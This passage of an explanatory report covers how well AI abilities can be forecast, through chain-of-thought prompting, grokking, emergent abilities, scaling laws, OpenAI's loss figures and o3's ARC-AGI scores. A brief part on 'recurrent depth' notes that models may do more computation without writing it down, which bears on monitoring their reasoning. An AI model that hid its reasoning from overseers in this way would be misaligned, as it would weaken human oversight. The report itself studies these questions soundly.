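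In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months from the GPT-3 paper to the technique's publication, and suggests that it may not be possible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before its release. The July 2020 posts make this less discouraging, because they show that people with no access to GPT-3's weights or training data found the technique within about two months by playing with the model. OpenAI's testers could have found it too if they had spent as long trying different prompts, but they would have had no way of knowing when they had tested enough.

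### Steps that nobody has to ask for

Developers now train models to write out reasoning steps. Gwern reports that by 2023, training on step-by-step reasoning generated by models had become standard and had produced large gains. Reasoning models go much further, learning by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of thought. Other models now write out their reasoning too. Gwern's directory lists a 2025 article by Maini on why "non-thinking" models have started "thinking out loud".

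Asking for steps should therefore help much less than it did in 2022, because the model would have written them anyway. Kojima's experiments showed an early sign of this. When eight worked examples in the prompt already had the model writing steps, adding "Let's think step by step" to them changed its MultiArith score from 93.0% to 92.8% and its GSM8K score from 48.7% to 51.5%.

Models still depend on writing out the steps. According to the directory's entry for a 2026 study by Woodruff and colleagues, frontier models that answer without a chain of thought have an estimated 50% chance of solving problems that take about three minutes, presumably for a person. This limit may be loosening as developers change how models compute. In September 2026 Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth",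 a technique that lets it depart from the usual step-by-step sequence. Judging by the name, the model can probably run its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. If so, the amount of computation per token is no longer fixed, and a model may do more of its working without writing it down.

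## Grokking: generalization long after training seemed finished

An OpenAI team training a very small network to do arithmetic saw it learn to solve new problems long after they would normally have stopped training. The network had memorised its examples quickly, but for a long time it got almost every new problem wrong. The team called this delayed learning grokking, a word from a Robert Heinlein novel that means understanding something completely.

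### Filling in the blanks

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, gave a network part of a table of answers and tested whether it could fill in the rest. One of the tables was for division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, and $x \div y$ is the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$. Modulo 5, for example, 3 ÷ 2 is 4, because 4 × 2 = 8, which wraps around to 3. Here is the table for division modulo 5 with half the answers hidden:

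| $x$ | ÷ 1 | ÷ 2 | ÷ 3 | ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |
| 1 | ? | 3 | ? | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | ? | 4 | ? |
| 3 | ? | 4 | 1 | ? |
| 4 | 4 | ? | ? | 1 |

A network can memorize the ten visible answers, but it has to find the rule to answer 2 ÷ 2. This is harder for the network than for the reader, because the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 3 comes after 2.

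The full table modulo 97 has 97 × 96 = 9,312 answers. The team trained a transformer on half of them and tested it on the other half. The model was the same type as GPT-3 but far smaller, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. Random guessing would get about 1% right.

| Training steps | Answers in the training half | Answers in the hidden half |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | nearly all correct | about chance |
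| 100,000 | nearly all correct | starting to improve |
| Close to 1,000,000 | nearly all correct | nearly all correct |

At the team's usual 512 examples per step, a million steps would show the network each training example about 110,000 times. The loss on the hidden half rose from about step 100 until about step 100,000. Developers normally take a rising loss like this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network is memorising its examples instead of learning the rule, and they usually stop training when they see it.

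The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the answers, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make it five to eight times as long. With much more data, the scores on seen and unseen answers rose together, with little delay. For the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

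### The run that somebody forgot to stop

Alethea Power, who led the team, described the discovery at a San Francisco conference in September 2022. "And then one day, we got lucky," Power said, "and by lucky, I mean forgetful." The team member training the network had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop it, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), which quotes the talk. Automatic tests then alerted the others to the network's unexpected accuracy.

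MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) says that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two of Power's co-authors, accidentally left some experiments running for "days rather than hours". It doesn't mention a vacation, and in Quanta's version one person left a single experiment running.

Power and colleagues explain in the paper that they deliberately raised the limit to a million steps to show how late generalisation could begin. The original discovery could still have been accidental, since they would have wanted to reproduce the effect before publishing it. The word "vacation" does not appear in the paper, as someone who posted the question *Who discovered grokking and why is the name hard to find?* on a forum pointed out.

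The accident is fairly well supported, because the team's leader described it in public and a second account agrees on the main point. The vacation is less certain. Both accounts were given after the fact, and a lucky accident makes a good story for a talk. But this one makes the team look careless, which is some reason to believe it, and because researchers usually stop training early, it is plausible that the team hadn't planned to train for so long.

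The researchers already had this ability in mind, but its timing surprised them. Burda and Edwards wanted to know how many sums a model had to see before it could add any two numbers. If they had stopped on schedule, they would presumably have concluded that the model needed more examples. Late improvement had some precedent. In 2019 researchers had shown that a network's error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again as training continues. Power and colleagues cite that work, but say that practitioners considered the effect unusual and were used to seeing only small late gains.

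### What was happening while the score stayed flat

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied such a network, a one-layer transformer they trained to add modulo 113 using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They worked out from its weights how the finished network did the sums.

It adds by rotation. The network turns each number $a$ into the sine and cosine of an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns as $a$ increases. It then uses trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine for $a + b$, and gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

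$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive constants. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Take 100 + 20, which is 120 and wraps around to 7. For $c = 7$, the quantity $a+b-c$ is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. If the network used only $k = 1$, the wrong answer 8 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But it used five values of $k$, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 7 scores 5 and 8 scores about −2.

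To check this account, the team deleted parts of the output. Deleting any one of the five waves made the network's answers worse. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%.

They could then go back through training and measure how much the network was relying on the five waves at each point. Restricted loss is the loss when only these waves remain in the output, so it falls as the general method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the waves are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory. Each training step used all the training examples, and the run had three phases:

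| Steps | Loss on unseen sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | It memorises the examples and makes no use of the five waves |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | high and flat | Restricted loss starts to fall, excluded loss rises, and the weights shrink |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling and the memorised answers disappear |

The network built its general method over about 8,000 steps, during which its scores on an ordinary test did not improve. The likely cause is weight decay, which pulls all the weights toward zero. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than the rotation method, so weight decay favours rotation. Quanta reports that the network does well on new sums only once it has also removed the memorised solution, which would otherwise interfere.

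This explanation doesn't cover every case. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar constraint, but Power's million-step run used no weight decay. Other researchers have suggested that training can sometimes impose a similar constraint by itself. Networks also differ in the methods they learn. According to Quanta, an MIT team that trained many networks on modular arithmetic could recognise the method in only about 40% of them, so a measure designed for one network may not work for another.

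The team could also calculate restricted and excluded loss only after studying the finished network, which showed them which five waves to track. Nanda and colleagues say that they had no way to predict when the jump would come, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. Nanda later reviewed *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the original write-up. He thought people often overrated it and said that the small model had made the analysis unusually easy.

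### Forecasting an onset from an internal precursor

Researchers have since proposed several early-warning signals for grokking. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of the measures used to study grokking, cites some of them. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, dated July 2026 and released in September, Howe argued that nobody had scored such signals as forecasts. That would require predicting when the ability will appear, with a margin of error, and counting false alarms in runs where it never does.

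Howe's main experiments concern induction, the kind of copying that the small Pythia models in the first section learned at different steps depending on their random starting weights. If a document contains the name "Okafor Lindqvist" and later the word "Okafor", a model with this ability predicts "Lindqvist". One attention component, the previous-token head, attaches to each word information about the word before it. Another, the induction head, then finds the word that followed the earlier "Okafor" and copies it. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that previous-token heads form first and that, in a study of 34 models, every model with more than one layer then changed abruptly at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

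Howe trained 30 two-layer models, which differed only in their random starting points, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run the previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold first, by a median of 975 steps, a lead of about 15% of the steps to onset. Howe used 15 runs to set a forecast interval about 300 steps wide, and all 15 remaining runs fell inside it. A forecast based only on the results of the other runs would have needed a range of 1,750 steps. The overall loss predicted the order of the runs just as well, but only 50 steps ahead, so it mostly detected a jump that was already under way.

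In stricter, blind tests, Howe fixed the rule and recorded it in a public repository before training new models. With a wider network and fewer repeated passages, the forecast was right for all ten runs. With a different artificial language, it was right for nine of ten, as expected from an interval designed to be right 90% of the time.

The fixed 975-step gap then failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, made the gap 2.27 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm came about 84% of the way to onset, and replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one. This rule passed a third blind test, on five runs at a new learning rate, but the test was easier because the forecast interval was wider. It ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, so an alarm at step 5,000 would give a forecast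 of 5,550 to 6,800, about four times as wide as the original interval.

To count false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The previous-token head set off no alarms in these models. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous word was useful even without induction, and the same signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was impossible. An alarm that also required the model to be getting slightly better at copying gave no false alarms, and in the new language it preceded the real onset of induction by a median of 1,900 steps.

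Howe calls the combined alarm "certified", with no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. That is encouraging, but an alarm with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing none in 33 runs. The failure in the new language is more informative. A part that a model needs for one ability may also be useful for something else, so its appearance doesn't guarantee that the ability will follow.

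Howe also tried to forecast grokking itself, using 466 runs. Under familiar conditions, the best method gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. That method stopped working when Howe intervened in training to change the timing of grokking. On one set of arithmetic networks, no method could keep the false alarm rate below 5%. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs.

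### How much carries over to large models

Grokking is the only case in this report in which researchers can watch an ability develop from start to finish and then repeat the process. The experiments need only a single graphics processor, and researchers can change the starting weights or the amount of data to see what affects when the ability appears. The results show that a network can make steady progress internally while its test score stays flat, so a developer who sees no improvement on a test can't infer that the ability isn't developing.

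These results are much weaker evidence that large models grok during pretraining. Long delays need a small dataset that the network can memorise and see many times. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that AI companies do the opposite, training on as much text as they can find. Google's PAIR research group likewise describes grokking as contingent, because it disappears when the model size, weight decay or amount of data isn't right. *Omnigrok* (2022) reported grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed an unusual setup. Communications of the ACM describes later work by Humayun and colleagues in which larger image networks and a language model developed delayed resistance to inputs altered to fool them. Mikhail Belkin, a theorist at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared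 with the range of tasks that networks now do.

Induction is a better guide, because real language models also acquire it abruptly. Howe found that the previous-token head came before induction in every public model examined from three families, Pythia and two generations of OLMo. But a public model is usually a single run with few saved copies, which is enough to show the order of events but not to test a forecast of when induction would appear. Induction also appears very early in training. Five billion tokens is less than 2% of the 300 billion on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, and nobody has shown that similar warning signs precede abilities that appear later.

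Howe names the main obstacles to using the method on the largest models. Most of the abilities that worry developers have no known precursor, and a company that trains one large model has no blocked runs from which to estimate false alarms. The method also follows a single run, so it does not apply directly to abilities that appear between one model size and the next. An internal alarm might have given Burda and Edwards a reason to keep training, because they already wanted the network to add, but GPT-3's developers would not have known to set one for building web pages.

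## GPT-4 and BIG-bench: predictable loss, unpredicted abilities

Howe's alarms follow a single model as it trains. A company planning a model much larger than any it has built can instead train a series of small models, plot their results and extend the line. This predicts the loss remarkably well. OpenAI did it for GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3 that it released in March 2023, and recorded some of its forecasts before training ended. But the method has been a poor guide to many particular skills.

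### What a scaling law predicts

The simplest scaling law relates a model's loss $L$ to the computing power $C$ that its developers spend on training it:

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to models of different sizes. The GPT-3 team got $a = 2.57$ and $b = 0.048$, with $C$ in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. The formula gives a loss of 2.06 at 100 petaflop/s-days, 1.84 at 1,000, and 1.73 at about 3,640, the amount used to train GPT-3.

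Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 10%. A loss of 2.06 means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of 13%, and a loss of 1.84 means 16%. Developers can calculate the loss before they pay for the larger model, which is why Ganguli and colleagues wrote that scaling laws "de-risk" investment. In their view, the laws make model-building less like trial and error and more like engineering.

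A fitted law holds only for a given way of training. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised spending extra computing power mostly on model size. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher using about as much computing power. Developers following the older advice could forecast their own loss quite accurately and still miss a lower loss they could have reached with the same computing power.

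The formula has no term for arithmetic, programming or any other skill. Besides GPT-3's three-digit sums, Ganguli and colleagues collected two examples of skills that rose sharply with model size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, guessing gives a score of 25%. Every version of Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full model scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write programs, the share of correct programs grew very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

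Several members of this Anthropic team, including Kaplan and Amodei, had worked on both the 2020 scaling laws and GPT-3. They had reason to stress how much they could predict, so their statement that specific abilities "can't be predicted ahead of time" is good evidence of what developers believed in early 2022.

### BIG-bench and the search for jumps

In June 2022, more than 400 researchers published *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi et al.), which introduced BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks they believed were beyond the language models of the time. They tested OpenAI and Google models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. Scores generally rose with model size but stayed low. Tasks that improved gradually tended to depend on knowledge or memory. Tasks whose scores jumped suddenly often required several steps or used scoring that gave no credit for near misses.

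One task was to name a film from a row of emoji, such as a girl and three fish. Quanta Magazine reported that the simplest models wrote that the movie was about "a man who is a man who is a man". Medium-sized models guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the largest correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. Ethan Dyer, a Google researcher who helped organise BIG-bench, told the magazine that he had tried to expect surprises and was surprised anyway, but he didn't say which abilities he meant.

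Jason Wei, who led the first study of chain-of-thought prompting, collected such cases with another group in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which popularized the term. The paper defined an ability as emergent if it could not have been predicted simply by extending the smaller models' scores. Its examples included converting words from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling and WiC, the word-meaning test on which GPT-3 had scored at chance. GPT-3's developers had suspected that it did poorly because it reads text from left to right, but PaLM reads the same way and, with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance.

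The size at which an ability appears also depends on the model family. Wei's group found that arithmetic improved sharply at 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. A developer who used one family's threshold to predict the other's would have been off by a factor of about five. Such thresholds can also move quickly, as when Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

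### GPT-4's forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is unusual in giving developers' forecasts as well as results. The team trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using 10,000 times less computing power, and measured their loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. They fitted a power law to these results and extended it to GPT-4's scale. The prediction was very close to GPT-4's final loss. They were predicting a substantial drop, since at the exponent the GPT-3 team had found, a 10,000-fold increase in computing power would cut the loss by more than a third.

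They also forecast a score on HumanEval, the test of writing short programs that OpenAI had built for Codex, from models that used 1,000 times less computing power. For this they needed a quantity that changes smoothly. They had each model attempt every problem many times, took the share of attempts that passed, and found that the average of its negative logarithm followed a power law:

$$\text{average of } -\log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\,C^{-k}.$$

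On an ordinary test, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts looks the same as one that succeeds once in 1,000. Taking the logarithm of their success rates makes the difference clear, so the smaller models' rare successes can be used as evidence.

The team registered these forecasts before training finished, using only information available before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group that the report plots, and almost as good for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. The company published the forecasts only alongside the results, so readers have to trust its account of when it made them. Still, the company reported a miss, which counts in its favour, and the AlphaGo and GPT-3 teams left no record as exact.

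However, OpenAI was forecasting how much better GPT-4 would be at a skill its developers already knew about and had a test for. Smaller models solved the 15 hardest problems too rarely to measure, so the method was least useful where a new ability might have appeared. The report gives no forecast for GPT-4's best-known result, a score in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam.

OpenAI cited a task called hindsight neglect as an example of how hard some abilities remain to predict. The task asks whether a decision was right, given the odds and the outcome. Suppose someone accepts a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and happens to win. The bet was still a bad decision, because it loses $89 on average. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on the task as they grew, and extending that trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still. Instead,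 GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly. A likely explanation is that the solved examples in the prompt all had outcomes that matched the quality of the decision. A medium-sized model is good enough to pick up this misleading pattern, while a larger one works out the odds. Wei had recently reported a similar reversal in Google's models, so there was a precedent by the time OpenAI published.

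### Does the jump come from the scoring?

The argument about all-or-nothing scoring, which the first section illustrated with three-digit sums, comes from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. The effect is stronger for longer answers. Suppose that six models of increasing size write ten-digit answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

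| Model | Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 90.4% |

The digit score rises by about ten points from each model to the next. The whole-answer score rises by ten points over the first four models, then by 80 over the last two. A short test makes the early scores look even flatter, because on 100 questions the first model would score zero about 91% of the time and the second about 55% of the time.

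Schaeffer's team tested this on real models. When they gave the GPT-3 family partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jumps in arithmetic largely disappeared. Testing on more questions showed that the smaller models were already doing better than chance. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other counting only the top-ranked choice. The team could also make image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

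This is strong evidence that much of the suddenness comes from how abilities are measured. Wei's group had already raised this possibility and found that, on several BIG-bench tasks, the probability of the right answer was improving while the usual scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that they could not use this to predict the model size at which the usual scores would rise sharply.

Users also tend to need the whole answer to be correct. An account number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, and an attack on a computer system either gets in or doesn't. The right-hand column of the table is therefore often the relevant one for deciding whether a model is safe to release, and its scores do jump suddenly. The digit scores are useful for forecasting. A developer who had seen the first four could guess that the next model would reach about 90%, and calculate its whole-answer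 score from that. But such a forecast requires a test of the right skill and a measure that happens to be smooth, and real errors are rarely as independent as in the example.

Some of the jumps remain even with smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular value and then rose, even on continuous measures. Models with the same loss also performed about equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If that held generally, loss would predict abilities better than parameter count, but researchers would still have to train a model past each threshold to find it.

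### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's base models, which have only been pretrained, going back to GPT-3.5. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, calls the loss log-perplexity and proposes that companies compare themselves by it and use it to set shared safety standards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that loss doesn't measure success at tasks.

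*OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, relays the post's figures. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason well in a chain of thought. Below 0.8, models made dramatic gains in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began solving long-standing open problems. The typical probability of the right next token was 37% at a loss of 0.99, 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76.

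OpenAI matched these abilities to loss values after seeing the models, so the list is not a prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes his remark, and nothing in the list gives reason to doubt it.

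The loss did not fall at a steady rate either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to the figures for OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss falls by 0.117 over the nine months to November, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. By the first section's measure of discontinuity, that puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of the earlier trend.

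If computing power grew at a steady rate and methods stayed the same, a scaling law would not produce this bend. The loss would fall by the same percentage each year, and so by slightly less in absolute terms. Either the inputs grew much faster or the methods improved. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane account in which both happened. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research and computing power at once.

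A rough calculation makes this plausible. With the GPT-3 team's exponent, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes

$$\left(\frac{0.91}{0.76}\right)^{1/0.048} \approx 43$$

times as much effective computing power, which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and datasets. They found that between 2019 and 2025 better data was worth 12 times as much computing power and better model recipes 3.7 times. Together that is about 44-fold in six years, or 3.5-fold in two. On those figures, two years of saved-up research would leave about a twelvefold increase for hardware to supply. The exponent comes from ordinary text in 2020 and OpenAI measured loss on code, so the true numbers could be quite different.

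Part of the bend may also be an artifact. Newer OpenAI models use a different token vocabulary, and the published figures may not correct for this. If a new vocabulary covered the same text in 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.01 without the model getting any worse. That increase is larger than the whole fall from 2022 through 2025, so even a much smaller effect could have hidden real progress in those years and made 2026 look more abrupt. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, also suspects that the curve's shape comes from the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test data is small. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that measurement problems explain the bend. Training on a larger share of code would also lower the loss on code by more than it improved the model in general.

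Loss thus remains predictable in the way OpenAI predicted it for GPT-4. A developer who has settled on a method and a budget can train small models and forecast the loss of the large one. There is much less evidence that loss can be forecast by calendar year, because the loss in a given year depends on what the developer manages to invent, fix and pay for. An outsider who extended the 2022–2025 trend would have been badly wrong about 2026. OpenAI's researchers knew what they were about to train and may not have been, though no forecast of theirs for these models seems to be public.

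Even a perfect forecast of loss would now leave out much of what a model can do. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models improved enormously through reinforcement learning and other later training. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this effect for reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best such models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' models.

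Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts half of the case in a reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve there and wrote that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn much of their skill at science and programming.

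According to DoNews, Pachocki expects models to have abilities that nobody yet has tests for once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate METR measured, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months. OpenAI's chart already includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, the company's latest public model.

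## Reasoning models on the ARC-AGI benchmarks

In December 2024 OpenAI announced the reasoning model o3, and the public saw how much reinforcement learning can add after pretraining. o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on which OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, had scored 5%. The makers of the test wrote that they were surprised, but it is much harder to establish whether OpenAI was.

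### A rule to find from a few examples

Each ARC puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, presented an example during OpenAI's announcement. Here is a simplified version, with 0 for black, 8 for light blue and 1 for dark blue:

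```
first grid     second grid
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
0 8 0 0 0      0 8 1 0 0
0 8 8 0 0      0 8 8 0 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
```

The rule is to put a dark blue square in the missing corner. If the new grid contains the same shape turned upside down, a person sees at once where the dark blue goes. In Kamradt's second, harder example, the solver had to count the coloured cells inside each yellow square and draw a border that depended on the count.

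François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced the test in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper proposed judging a system by how efficiently it learns new skills, because a system can become good at almost any single task with enough preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest version, cites Go as a game where memorisation and retrieval had allowed claims of superhuman AI performance. Chollet tried to prevent this by giving each puzzle its own rule, so that a store of solved puzzles doesn't contain the answer to the next one, and only a handful of examples, too few for statistical learning. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and Chollet kept 100 of them private.

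ARC-AGI-1 went unbeaten for five years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score was 20% in 2020 and about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in between. GPT-3 had scored 0%. The foundation's annual report, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), put the new record at 55.5% and still described the test as unbeaten on 5 December 2024, two weeks before the o3 announcement.

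Specialised programs had set the record. Many early entries tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. In 2024 the leading teams also used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on each puzzle's examples before it answers. The size of o3's leap therefore depends on the comparison, since it scored 70 points above GPT-4o but only about 20 above the best specialised program.

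### How a reasoning model is trained

Developers start with a pretrained language model and a large supply of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several chains of thought for the same problem, each ending in an answer, and the checker gives each attempt a reward $r$, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the simplest version of the method, the computer then changes the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

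$$(r - \bar{r})\,\nabla_{\theta} \log P_{\theta}(c, y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $c$ the chain of thought, $y$ the answer and $\bar{r}$ the average reward for that problem. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make the attempt more probable. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the update makes each right attempt more probable with a strength of 0.75 and each wrong one less probable with a strength of 0.25.

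The developers don't have to specify which steps the model should write. If it gets more answers right when it checks its work or abandons a bad approach, training makes those habits more common. The method needs a reliable way to grade answers, and ARC puzzles are easy to grade because an answer either matches the correct grid or doesn't.

A user can then give the model more computation for a difficult question, either by letting it write a longer chain of thought or by having it make more attempts. With o3, OpenAI used the second method to raise its ARC score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), written by Chollet, gives these results for 100 private puzzles:

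| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 335,000 | $27 | 75.7% |
| High compute | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

Dividing tokens by attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both rows, so o3's individual attempts were no longer at the high setting. It made 170 times as many attempts and scored 12 points higher.

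The usual way to combine attempts is to submit the most common answer. Suppose a model gets a puzzle right on 30% of its attempts and never makes the same mistake twice. With six attempts, the right answer appears at least twice only 58% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, it appears about 300 times and is almost certain to be the most common. If the model keeps making the same mistake, extra attempts don't help, which may be why the high setting still failed on some puzzles that people find easy.

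The costs are rough because OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize based its estimates on other models' prices. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the original figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles at the low setting, or about $17 each. Chollet and colleagues later estimated $200 per puzzle at the low setting and $20,000 at the high one, before ARC Prize settled on the figures in the table. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5.

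### The version that people could use

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, or about 300. The rules allowed this, since Chollet published those puzzles for training, but it made the comparison with GPT-4o unfair. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* that OpenAI had left many people with an exaggerated idea of what it had shown. The most useful test would have been to run the same model without the ARC training, and Chollet agreed, but nobody did this.

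OpenAI said it had not trained the version of o3 it released in April 2025 directly on ARC, though some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize did not count that result.

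The lack of ARC training could explain the drop from 75.7% to 53%, but OpenAI had also reduced the model's computation and tuned it for chat. Still, 53% is about ten times GPT-4o's score, and the 300 puzzles cannot explain that gap. Most of the improvement over ordinary language models therefore seems to have been general. Models of this kind had also improved sharply at competition mathematics.

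Part of the jump may also come from copying numbers more accurately, which is simpler than reasoning. Mike Bober-Irizar, whose analysis appears in thezvi's round-up of reactions, *o3, Oh My*, found that language models did much worse on larger grids, though people did not. When the same puzzles were enlarged, o1-mini, a small version of o3's predecessor, solved 80% fewer. A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right, so a modest gain in accuracy could look like a large gain in reasoning, as with the scoring of sums. If errors are independent, raising the accuracy per cell from 99% to 99.9% raises the share of 20 × 20 grids completed from 2% to 67%.

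### Chollet's surprise and OpenAI's

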